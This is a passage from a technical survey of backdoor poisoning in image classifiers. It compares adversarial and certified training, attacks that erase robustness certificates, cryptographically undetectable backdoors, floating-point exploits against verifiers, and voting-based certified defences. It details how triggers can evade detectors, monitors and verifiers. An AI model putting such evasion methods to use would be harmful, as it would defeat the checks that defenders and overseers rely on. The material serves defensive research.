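For comparison, Weng and colleagues used ordinary training with dirty-label stickers. At the 5% rate, 81.6% of the images that spectral signatures removed were poisoned, as were 100% of those that activation clustering removed. Both the training method and the kind of poisoning differ here, so the comparison cannot show that adversarial training caused the filters to fail. Clean-label images may be harder to filter in any network, because a marked truck labelled "truck" looks much like the other trucks.

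Better detection did not always stop the attack either. In the supplementary results of Weng and colleagues, the dirty-label attack on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still succeeded on 98.9% of images after filtering with spectral signatures, but on 0.7% after activation clustering.

On ImageNet, activation clustering lowered the attack success rate against the adversarially trained network from 65.4% to 11.9%, but it also removed many clean images of the target class. The network then correctly classified only 8% of clean test images from that class, down from 38%. Weng and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack became weaker because the network rarely predicted the target class.

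Neural Cleanse worked better after adversarial training. It reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained network, adds the trigger to images with random labels and trains the network further, so that the network learns to ignore it. These are the attack success rates before and after the repair:

| Data set and trigger | Dirty-label, ordinary training | Clean-label, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
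| CIFAR-10, sticker | 100%, 0.1% | 99.9%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, complex watermark | 99.7%, 39.3% | 92.7%, 1.2% |
| ImageNet, sticker | 98.1%, 2.3% | 65.4%, 1.1% |
| ImageNet, complex watermark | 96.3%, 39.8% | 49.7%, 4.0% |

The sticker was easy to remove from either network. Neural Cleanse could partly reconstruct the complex watermark from the adversarially trained ImageNet network, but not from the ordinary one. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to resist both attacks. The kind of poisoning also differs here, so the benefit may not come entirely from adversarial training. An attacker who controls the training code can also evade Neural Cleanse, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did.

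### How far the evidence reaches

The basic effect of adversarial training on this attack seems well established, since it appears on three data sets and with several triggers, poisoning rates and network sizes. A reviewer who had asked for more evidence on other points concluded that the trade-off Weng and colleagues describe is real, though its source and the factors that influence it need more study. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still cites it, along with four later papers, as a general observation about robust models.

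The exact percentages are less reliable. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ordinary training, the sticker succeeded on 64.1% of images in one of the team's networks and 99.9% in another. This 36-point gap comes from differences in architecture and training settings, and it is as large as the increase that adversarial training produced on CIFAR-10. Comparisons between training methods are therefore meaningful only when everything else stays the same. The tables also give only one figure for each setting and don't show how much it varies between training runs.

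The case against certified training rests on much less evidence, mainly one comparison on MNIST. The test covered only one certified training method, IBP, and two data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence because the IBP network classified only about half of the clean images correctly, so it had learned much less about the natural classes than the ordinary network. Any reliable pattern may therefore have easily dominated its predictions.

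A later experiment on MNIST also supports this view. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, added 1% poisoned images to the training data, each with a white 4 × 4 patch and a random label. They trained fully connected networks normally, with PGD or with CROWN-IBP, at radii from 0.01 to 0.05. On test images with the patch, average accuracy fell to 29.3% after ordinary training, 30.9% after adversarial training and 8.8% after CROWN-IBP. Guessing would give about 10%, so the patch seems to have completely overridden the digit in the certifiably trained networks.

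This result makes it less likely that the IBP finding was peculiar to one network or implementation, although it is not a direct replication. Lorenz and colleagues designed their attack for a different purpose, to remove certificates, and random labels do not send images to a chosen class, so there is no attack success rate to compare. Adversarial training also made almost no difference in their test, perhaps because the radii were so small.

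SABR and MTL-IBP, which appeared after Weng's experiments, combine adversarial training with IBP. The sticker worked better after either adversarial training or IBP alone than after ordinary training, so the combination probably has the same weakness. For 1-Lipschitz networks, the nearest evidence comes from a penalty that limits how fast the scores can change, which Weng and colleagues tested without certificates. Used alone, the penalty lowered the attack success rate on MNIST from 17.2% to 5.7% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 64.1% to 75.6%. These results are too inconsistent to support a prediction about networks that enforce such a limit strictly.

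At least one experiment with PGD training found the opposite effect. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor in 5% of the training data succeeded every time after ordinary training and never after adversarial training. With more poisoned data, it still succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the adversarially trained network's error on its own training data rose from 2% to 7%, as if it had not fit the poisoned examples, while the ordinary network's error was 1%. These results would be expected if the poisoned examples had wrong labels and the trigger was small enough for adversarial training to resist. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, by Gao, Wu and colleagues, likewise concludes that the type and size of the training perturbations matter, and that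 common choices stop only certain triggers.

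## The view that the outcome depends on which perturbations are trained against

Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor or almost remove it, depending on how it perturbs the training images. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that the trade-off Weng and colleagues reported is incomplete. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, training against moderate changes in pixel values left patch triggers fully effective, but training against slight distortions of the image made them almost ineffective. For a faint trigger spread over the whole image, training against changes in pixel values worked better. No proofs back these results, and certified training is most advanced for changes in pixel values, the type of perturbation that helped least against patches.

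### Four attacks and four kinds of perturbation

Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used four attacks, with these settings on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images | Share of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 × 3 checkerboard patch | correct | 0.5% |
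| Label-consistent | patches in all four corners | correct | 0.5% |
| Blended | faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | changed | 5% |
| WaNet | slight, smooth warping of the whole image | changed | 5% |

The label-consistent attack also adds adversarial perturbations to the poisoned images. These make the natural features less useful, so the network is more likely to learn the patch.

Gao's team repeated the training with four kinds of perturbation. The first limits the change in each pixel's value (the ℓ∞ norm, with radii from 4/255 to 16/255), and the second limits the overall change in pixel values across the image (the ℓ2 norm). *Spatial* perturbations move pixels to slightly different positions. *Perceptual* perturbations limit the change in a network's internal activations, which roughly measures how different two images look to a person.

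### Why distortions work against patches

With ℓ∞ perturbations, the BadNets patch became more effective as the radius rose to 12/255, where it worked on every test image and standard accuracy was about 80%. This agrees with what Weng's team found at 8/255. At 16/255, however, the attack success rate fell almost to zero and standard accuracy fell to about 70%.

The reason for this reversal is unclear. The perturbations cannot erase a high-contrast checkerboard, which changes pixels by far more than 16/255. Low accuracy alone does not explain the reversal either, because Weng's IBP network classified only 51% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and its backdoor still worked every time at the same poisoning rate of 0.5%.

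Training against spatial perturbations gave a much better result. With the smallest budget, 0.025, the BadNets patch succeeded on 3.03% of images, compared with 100% under ordinary training, while standard accuracy was 84.21% instead of 94.82%. Larger spatial budgets did not make the backdoor stronger again.

Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial perturbations break up the patch, and a small calculation shows how they could. If the budget of 0.025 uses the common scale on which an image runs from −1 to 1, it allows a shift of 0.4 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Shifting a black pixel (0) that far towards a white neighbour (1) changes its value by 0.4, or 102/255, which is more than 12 times the radius of 8/255 used in ordinary ℓ∞ training. In a smooth part of the image, the same shift changes almost nothing.

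Separate experiments support the idea that patch backdoors depend on exact placement. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), Li, Zhai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with a 3 × 3 patch in one corner. When they moved the patch by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey part of the patch also weakened the attack, but lightening it did not.

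### Whole-image triggers reverse the ranking

The Blended attack mixes a picture t into the image x:

δ(x) = (1 − α)x + αt

Here α sets how visible the picture is. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, but it also lowered standard accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. Training with spatial perturbations alone left the success rate at about 80%. Training with any of the perturbation types easily stopped the WaNet attack.

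A likely reason is that a faint picture, like the many faint pixels in the earlier example of robust features, provides a little evidence for the target class at each pixel. An ℓ∞ perturbation can weaken all of this evidence at once, while a slight shift mainly affects the picture's edges.

Training can keep a network from learning a backdoor trigger even if the trigger changes pixels by more than the training radius. A trigger blended into an image with weight α changes each pixel by α(t − x), where x is the pixel's original value and t is the trigger's value. With α = 0.1, the change could be as large as 25/255. Training at 4/255 might still keep the network from learning this trigger, but a certificate at 4/255 would not cover it.

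### Random perturbations are not enough

Finding adversarial perturbations takes extra computation, so Gao and colleagues also tried random ones. They used random spatial transformations against BadNets and Gaussian noise against Blended, with σ setting the strength. Each cell gives standard accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Training | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82%, 100% | 94.50%, 98.47% |
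| Adversarial (spatial 0.025, or ℓ∞ 4/255) | 84.21%, 3.03% | 87.17%, 4.56% |
| Random, σ = 0.05 | 89.73%, 77.17% | 91.70%, 88.82% |
| Random, σ = 0.1 | 83.68%, 44.98% | 86.92%, 56.86% |
| Random, σ = 0.15 | 80.49%, 9.89% | 83.28%, 23.38% |
| Random, σ = 0.2 | 63.92%, 14.23% | 79.38%, 12.53% |

At σ = 0.1, training with random perturbations reduced accuracy about as much as training with adversarial ones, but the attacks succeeded more than ten times as often with random perturbations. Distorting the patch is therefore only part of the explanation. An adversarial search looks for the changes that most harm the network's performance, so it probably concentrates on the trigger once the network starts to rely on it.

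### Combining two kinds of perturbation

A defender does not know which kind of trigger to expect. *Composite adversarial training*, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, therefore uses ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 together with spatial perturbations of 0.025. They compared it with four other defences, on three BadNets patches, two Blended triggers, the label-consistent attack and WaNet. For these tests they changed the labels of the BadNets images and, on CIFAR-10, poisoned 1% of the data instead of 0.5% in the two patch attacks. The table gives averages over the seven attacks, again with standard accuracy first:

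| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41%, 97.24% | 75.89%, 97.85% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17%, 79.00% | 60.29%, 43.90% |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20%, 7.77% | 61.80%, 20.80% |
| Differentially private training | 70.74%, 75.51% | 23.24%, 48.00% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48%, 61.16% | 64.32%, 45.09% |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60%, 2.44% | 56.18%, 5.46% |

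The composite method had the lowest average attack success rate on both data sets, and on CIFAR-10 no attack succeeded on more than 6% of images. The highest attack success rate against it was 22.88%, for a Blended trigger of random noise on CIFAR-100. Neural attention distillation came closest on CIFAR-10 and kept more accuracy, but it needs clean data, which the composite method does not.

Standard accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, which Gao and colleagues call a major limitation.

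Spatial perturbations account for the protection against patches. Combining them with ℓ2 or perceptual perturbations worked about as well as combining them with ℓ∞ perturbations. Combining ℓ∞ and perceptual perturbations stopped Blended and WaNet but not BadNets or the label-consistent attack.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against adversarial training. The attacker leaves the trigger out of the training data and instead adds small perturbations to 1% of the images, without changing their labels. The attacker optimises these perturbations to make an adversarially trained network misclassify images with the trigger, and retrains a network during the optimisation to simulate the defender's training.

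With perturbations of up to 16/255, this attack succeeded on 48.68% of images after ordinary training but on only 2.49% after ℓ∞ training at 8/255. With smaller perturbations, the success rate after ℓ∞ training was about the same, at 2.67% to 2.79%.

The adaptive attack's failure is weak evidence that the defence resists informed attackers. The attack was less effective than a plain BadNets patch, which succeeds every time after ordinary training and which ℓ∞ training at 8/255 does not stop. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. They tested the attack only against ℓ∞ training, not spatial or composite training.

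An attacker could prepare for spatial training more simply by randomly transforming the poisoned images before training, so that the network learns to recognise the trigger in many positions. Li, Zhai and colleagues tried this against a defence that transforms test images. Shrinking and padding each image lowered the success rate of BadNets on one network from 100% to 1.6%, but the attack evaded the defence when the poisoned images had been randomly transformed before training. Because the defence acts at test time, the result may not carry over to spatial adversarial training, but it shows that a patch backdoor need not depend on exact placement.

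Some newer triggers resist adversarial training even though they are not patches in a fixed place. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 architectures much more robust to PGD but did not lower Grond's success rate. High adversarial accuracy therefore does not rule out a backdoor, even when the trigger resembles the perturbations used in training.

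### Labels still matter

Two other recent works favour adversarial training, but their evidence probably applies mainly to dirty-label poisoning. In the PGD experiments in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, the network seemed not to fit the poisoned examples, which is what conflicting labels would cause. As the amount of poisoned data increased, its training error rose to 33%, but its error on clean test data rose to only 6%, so it still learned the real classes.

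*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) presents a theory of repeated dirty-label poisons. It models the network as kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples, and treats adversarial training as a penalty on the network's input gradients. The penalty provably makes the poison less effective, but it also degrades the model somewhat.

In Weng and colleagues' experiments on clean-label poisoning, the same kind of penalty had the opposite effect, and even a weak penalty raised the sticker's success rate on CIFAR-10. The theory may therefore be right about dirty-label poisoning but leave the clean-label case unsettled. Spatial training stopped the patch even when the poisoned images had correct labels.

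### Certified training against patches

Gao's result at 16/255 offers little help to certified training with ℓ∞ balls, because the best ReLU networks certify only about 35% of CIFAR-10 images even at 8/255. Certifying against a different set of perturbations is more promising.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues extended IBP to patches with any content in any position. For each position, their method gives every pixel inside the patch the interval from 0 to 1, keeps every other pixel at its exact value, and uses IBP to bound the margins. It then takes the lowest bound on each margin across all positions. An n × n patch fits into an m × m image in (m − n + 1)² positions, so certifying a CIFAR-10 image against 5 × 5 patches takes 784 passes.

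Training their largest network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days, so they trained it on a few positions at a time, chosen at random or by a second network that predicts the worst ones. They checked every position only after training.

A certificate against 5 × 5 patches would cover the stickers in the backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10. The stickers are 3 × 3 and fit inside such a patch, so adding one cannot change the prediction for a certified image. As with ℓ∞ certificates, the proof holds for the final weights even if the training data was poisoned.

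In theory, patch training also makes the backdoor harder to learn, for the same reasons that ℓ∞ training hinders triggers inside its ball. The loss trains the network to classify a clean truck with the sticker added as a truck, and a marked copy with a different label also conflicts with the clean original. ℓ∞ training with radius 8/255 creates neither obstacle, because the ball around a clean image contains no copy with a high-contrast sticker.

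Certificates for pixel-value changes rarely extend to patches. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) tested certified robustness to 2 × 2 patches in networks trained with SABR, which applies IBP to small boxes. The networks were certifiably robust on 68.9% of MNIST images but on no CIFAR-10 images. The researchers' own method, which trains against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together and encourages their bounds to agree, raised these figures by up to 8.5 percentage points on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. This supports Gao's point that the choice of perturbations matters, although a certified accuracy of zero may partly reflect loose bounds.

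### Certified training against distortions

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) used IBP to train networks against rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. Their method computes the range of values each pixel can take over a small range of transformation settings, such as rotation angles, and passes these intervals through the network. To certify a wide range of angles, it splits the range into small pieces and verifies each one. Training uses a randomly chosen piece each time.

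These are results for both methods, with the largest network of Chiang and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Data set and permitted change | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any 2 × 2 patch | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, any 5 × 5 patch | 92.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, any 2 × 2 patch | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, any 5 × 5 patch | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 94.2% |
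| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels each way | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The figures for rotation are much better than those for 5 × 5 patches, but they are less informative about backdoors. Rotating a clean image never produces a sticker, so a certificate against rotation does not cover the triggered image. Any protection would have to come from the training itself, as it did for Gao and colleagues. Rotation also moves the whole image together, whereas spatial adversarial training can break up a patch by moving neighbouring pixels in different directions.

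In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020), Ruoss, Baader and colleagues certified networks against perturbations closer to those Gao's team used. These were *vector fields*, which move each pixel separately by up to a stated distance. For one network, they certified 42% of 100 CIFAR-10 images when each pixel could move by up to 0.4 pixels in each direction, and 51% when neighbouring pixels also had to move similarly. Their method verifies trained networks, but its first step produces an interval for every pixel, which IBP training could use. *DeformRS* (2021) uses randomised smoothing to give probabilistic certificates for similar distortions.

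The main experiments on these certified methods used clean training data. They measure how well the networks resist changes at test time, but not how many certificates would remain after poisoning or whether the training would suppress a backdoor. Certified patch training has the strongest theoretical case because its certificates would cover the sticker, but on CIFAR-10 it leaves about 70% of images without a certificate against 5 × 5 patches.

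## Poisoning aimed at the certificate itself

If a system acts only on certified predictions, an attacker can disable it by making the proofs fail, even if every prediction stays correct. Lorenz and colleagues showed that a small patch can make certification fail in networks that remain accurate and certifiable on clean test images. Other attackers can shrink the certificates of a whole class without a trigger, or build a network whose adversarial examples nobody else can find. A sound verifier still cannot prove anything false about such networks, unless rounding makes the deployed network differ from the one it analysed.

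### What a missing proof costs

*Offline certification* measures, before deployment, how many test images a verifier can certify. *Online certification* runs the verifier on every live input. If the verifier finds no proof, the system abstains and a fallback takes over, such as a simpler model, a set of fixed rules or a person.

Offline figures don't cover triggered inputs, because a clean test set contains none. Online certification does cover them, but it lets an attacker overload the fallback. If the system abstains on a share a of its inputs, then

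average cost per input = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

Suppose the model takes 0.01 seconds per input and sends any input it abstains on to a human reviewer, who takes 10 seconds. The average time per input is 0.31 seconds if the model abstains on 3% of inputs and 6.61 seconds if it abstains on 66%, which gives the reviewers 22 times as much work. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware. An attacker who hides a trigger in a widely used code library could send so many apps to manual review that the store can no longer release updates.

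### How a correct prediction loses its certificate

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows how a trigger can remove a proof without changing the prediction. Starting from (0.6, 0.2), suppose a trigger raises x₂ to 0.25:

| | x₂ = 0.2 | x₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| IBP lower bound at radius 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Exact smallest margin at radius 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

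The prediction is still correct, and the network is still robust at this radius, but IBP can no longer prove that robustness. The trigger moved x₂ by only half the certified radius. The clean input's certificate guarantees that such a change won't alter the prediction, but not that the changed input can also be certified.

A larger certificate does give that guarantee. If IBP certifies an input at radius ε + τ, it also certifies every input within τ of it at radius ε. This is because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, and IBP's intervals never widen when the box shrinks. In the example, IBP certifies the clean input at 0.11, so a system that requires a radius of 0.06 will not abstain on it after any change of up to 0.05.

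Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Measuring the certified share at ε + τ would give such a guarantee for small triggers on the tested images, though they do not propose this. The measurement would not help against their own trigger, a white patch that changes pixels by far more than any radius they certified.

### Proofs that fail when a patch appears

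Lorenz and colleagues studied one attacker who can only add images to the training data and another who controls the training itself, as a supplier of finished models would. The first attacker used the randomly labelled patch images described earlier, again adding 1%. The team used a verifier based on CROWN and counted every prediction certified as stable, including wrong ones.

These are the shares of MNIST predictions they could certify at a radius of 0.02:

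| Attack and training method | Clean images, no attack | Clean images, after attack | Images with patch, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, ordinary training | 87.5% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Poisoned data, PGD training | 92.1% | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Poisoned data, CROWN-IBP | 97.3% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Attacker controls training | 97.3% | 97.1% | 14.6% |

The patch had almost no effect on networks that had not been attacked. A second verifier, DeepPoly, gave nearly the same results for the three networks with poisoned data, so the failures were not specific to one verifier. But both verifiers use linear bounds and are incomplete, so the figures do not show how many of the uncertified predictions an adversarial example could change.

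In all four cases, the patch also made many predictions wrong. In another variant, the attacker controlled the training and also trained the network to classify patched images correctly. Accuracy on patched images was then 98.6%, almost the same as on clean ones. At a radius of 0.05, the verifier certified 94.1% of clean images but no patched images, whose certified rate was 95 percentage points lower than with the network trained without an attack. At a radius of 0.01, it still certified 95.7% of patched images. Classifying those images correctly probably requires some margin, so the attack mainly removes the larger certificates.

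The paper's abstract attributes the 95-point drop to 1% of poisoned data, but that drop comes from this variant, in which the attacker also controls the training. The largest drop from poisoned data alone was 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, with ordinary training at a radius of 0.02. The table gives 15.6% rather than 3.5% for the same setting, so separate runs apparently differ by more than 10 points. Half as much poisoned data still lowered the share to 8.9%.

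The attack also worked on German traffic signs. For a small convolutional network trained with CROWN-IBP, the certified share at a radius of 0.005 was 82.2% on clean images and 40.8% on patched ones. For a larger network with adversarial training, the certified share fell from 50% to 32% at a radius of 0.003.

CROWN-IBP training at large radii gave a different and arguably worse result. On MNIST at 0.05, the verifier certified 93.6% of the patched images. The average accuracy reported earlier was 8.8%, so most of these certificates must have been for wrong digits. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that the training put so much weight on robustness that the network learned to predict arbitrary digits with wide margins.

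Existing backdoor defences did little against the poisoned data. Pruning three quarters of the neurons in the last hidden layer raised the certified share of patched images from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean images. Neural Cleanse found nothing, because this attack has no target class.

### Shrinking the certificates of a whole class

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that reduces certificates without using a trigger. The attacker makes faint changes to training images of one class, at most 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and leaves the labels correct. The defender trains a network on these images and certifies it by randomised smoothing, which derives an ℓ2 radius from the majority vote over noisy copies of an image.

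Faint changes to training images can shrink the certified radius of a clean test image. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by brightness, with a threshold halfway between the class averages of 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold is 0.5, so an image of brightness 0.2 has a certified radius of 0.3. If an attacker darkens every training image of the darker class by 0.1, the threshold moves to 0.45, and a clean test image of brightness 0.2 has a radius of only 0.25.

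Mehra and colleagues measured the *average certified radius* on clean test images of the attacked class, counting misclassified images as zero. The classes were the digit 8 and ships. Each cell gives the value without poisoning first and with poisoning second, for noise of standard deviation 0.25:

| Training method | MNIST, average radius | CIFAR-10, average radius | CIFAR-10, share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
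| Gaussian noise | 0.896, 0.325 | 0.521, 0.059 | 85.8%, 26.8% |
| MACER, which maximises the radius | 0.915, 0.431 | 0.593, 0.379 | 83.8%, 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training | 0.896, 0.672 | 0.504, 0.271 | 78.8%, 55.8% |

SmoothAdv resisted the attack best on MNIST, losing about a quarter of its average radius. On CIFAR-10 it lost almost half, while MACER lost about a third. Poisoned images designed for one training method also reduced the certificates of networks trained with the others. The team did not attack ImageNet because the optimisation needs too much computation.

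These shorter certified radii reflect a real loss of robustness. For the network trained with Gaussian noise, the average ℓ2 change PGD needed to make it misclassify a ship fell from 1.754 to 0.132 after poisoning.

A defender can detect this attack on a clean test set if they break down the results by class. If the other nine CIFAR-10 classes kept their certificates, the fall from 85.8% to 26.8% for ships would lower the overall share by only about 6 points. The defender also needs a reference figure from clean data, since some classes are harder to certify.

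### A network that only looks robust

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

Their first construction can add such a backdoor to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. This remains true if the algorithm can read the weights, although they may reveal that the network contains a signature check.

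The second construction also hides the backdoor from people who can read the weights. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features, where training adjusts only the output layer. The company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one. A similar construction for networks with one hidden ReLU layer relies on a different hardness assumption.

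Goldwasser and colleagues then consider a training algorithm that always produces perfectly robust networks. If the algorithm has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce a network that has an adversarial example for every input but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a robust one. They call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

The obstacle does not produce false certificates, for the same reason that poisoned data does not. If the key turns x into an x′ within ε of x that has a different prediction, a sound verifier given the actual weights must return "not verified" for x. The verifier's bound covers every point in the ball, so this holds even if nobody can find x′ without the key. PGD has to find x′, so adversarial accuracy measured with PGD can be very high on the same network.

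The proof also implies that a backdoor that works on every input within radius ε can be undetectable only if IBP certifies few or no inputs at that radius on honestly trained networks. If IBP certified a substantial share of inputs on those networks, the backdoor would be detectable, because IBP is efficient to run and would certify none on the backdoored network.

Later work both narrows and extends the 2022 result. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based construction can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Their own backdoor works in deep networks with a random first layer. It makes distant inputs produce almost identical outputs, which a certificate against small input changes does not address. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*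 (2026) claims to extend the original guarantee to modern image classifiers.

An attacker who can only poison labels has less power. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor by repeating the attacker's training procedure on those examples. The theorem does not provide a way to obtain these examples, and it covers reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether one exists.

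### Where soundness can fail in practice

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In single precision, for instance, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The order of additions also affects the result, and it can change from one machine or run to another.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the operations. All the verifiers they tested issued guarantees that the deployed networks violated. They also proved that interval methods, including IBP, can fail in this way even if their bounds are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that verifiers which ignore rounding give no guarantee against malicious weights.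 A defender who gets a network from an untrusted supplier therefore needs a proof about the computation that will actually run. Such a proof is easier with fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits.

### Monitoring live certification rates

Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle the system's full load. Comparing the certified share of live inputs with the share on clean test data would take fewer resources. They do not discuss this precaution, but it follows from their results. For their CROWN-IBP network at a radius of 0.02, the certified share would be 97.2% without triggers and about 91% if a tenth of the inputs had the patch. Over 1,000 inputs, chance alone moves the share by about half a percentage point, so the drop would be obvious.

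If 1% of the inputs had the patch, the drop would be about 0.6 points and hard to distinguish from chance. An attacker who needs one car to misread one sign would go unnoticed. Harmless changes, such as bad weather or a new camera, can also lower the share, so an alarm does not prove an attack. The alarm also does not restore the missing certificates, so the system still needs its fallback.

Monitoring does not help if the attacker obtains a certificate for a wrong prediction. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) notes that an adversarial input with a certified radius of zero would probably prompt an inspection, so it studies attacks whose inputs receive non-zero certificates. Poisoning can also produce certified wrong predictions, without a search for such inputs. On the CROWN-IBP network, 94.8% of clean images and 93.6% of patched images received certificates at a radius of 0.05, so a monitor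 would have shown almost no change while the network misread most of the patched digits.

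## The view that the training data must be certified: voting and randomisation

A test-time certificate is a proof about weights that an attacker may already have influenced. Some researchers therefore want a proof that the prediction would be the same for every training set the attacker could have produced. Nobody can check those training sets one by one, so the usual approach is to train many networks on different parts or different noisy versions of the data and let them vote. If the attacker can change only a few votes, a clear majority survives. Voting alone doesn't cover a trigger in the test image, but adding an IBP-style test-time certificate for each network extends the guarantee to backdoors. The main weakness is that most attacks in the literature poison more examples than these methods can certify against.

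### One poisoned example, one vote

The simplest method is *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA), which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. The defender splits the training set into N non-overlapping parts and trains one network on each part. To classify an image, the defender takes a vote among the N networks and chooses the label with the most votes.

The proof requires two conditions. First, the part an example is assigned to must depend only on the example itself, for instance on a number computed from its pixels, so that inserting one example does not move any others. Second, training must be deterministic, which the defender can arrange by fixing the random seeds. Each example the attacker inserts or deletes then affects only one network, and training gives the other N − 1 exactly the same weights as before.

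Let N₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and N₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each of r changes takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The winner stays ahead if

N₁ − r > N₂ + r, or r < (N₁ − N₂)/2

Suppose that 100 networks vote on an image, with 70 votes for one label, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for other labels. If poisoning changes 24 votes, the worst possible count is 46 to 44, so the prediction stays the same. If it changes 25, the count can be 45 to 45, and the outcome depends on how the system breaks ties. The poisoned examples may contain stickers, wrong labels or anything else, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any network they affect.

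Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, count an altered example as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The altered version may go into a different part from the original, so one alteration can affect two networks. A limit of 24 changes therefore covers 24 inserted images but only 12 altered ones.

Splitting the training data into more parts lets the certificate cover more changes to the data, but each network then learns from less of it. With 100 parts, each network trains on 600 images for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. A better way of splitting the data may not help much, because according to Zhang and colleagues, a conjecture in the literature implies that DPA is asymptotically optimal against poisoning without triggers.

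### Why voting alone does not cover the trigger

DPA's guarantee applies to one fixed image. In the example, 24 changes to the training data cannot alter the prediction for the clean image, but this guarantee does not cover the triggered image, which all 100 networks receive, including those trained only on clean data.

Suppose the trigger also acts as an adversarial example and moves 20 votes from the winner to the runner-up. The count is now 50 to 40, and six poisoned examples are enough to make it 44 to 46. The attack succeeds with a quarter of the 24 changes that the clean image could withstand.

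The defender can instead compute the limit for the triggered image. If it is at least as large as the number of changes the attacker made, networks trained on clean data would have chosen the same label for the same triggered image. The poisoning has then gained the attacker nothing. *RAB* makes this its goal:

f(δ(x); A(D′)) = f(δ(x); A(D))

This equation has the triggered image on both sides, so it can hold even if the trigger also fools the clean networks. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, object that such a definition does not cover an attacker who changes the training data and the test input together. Their definition, like PECAN's, compares the prediction on the triggered image after poisoning with the prediction on the clean image before poisoning.

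The right definition depends on what the defender wants to know. The definition in *RAB* is enough to show that poisoning did no harm. A driver needs the stronger one, because a car that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it is dangerous even if nobody poisoned its training data.

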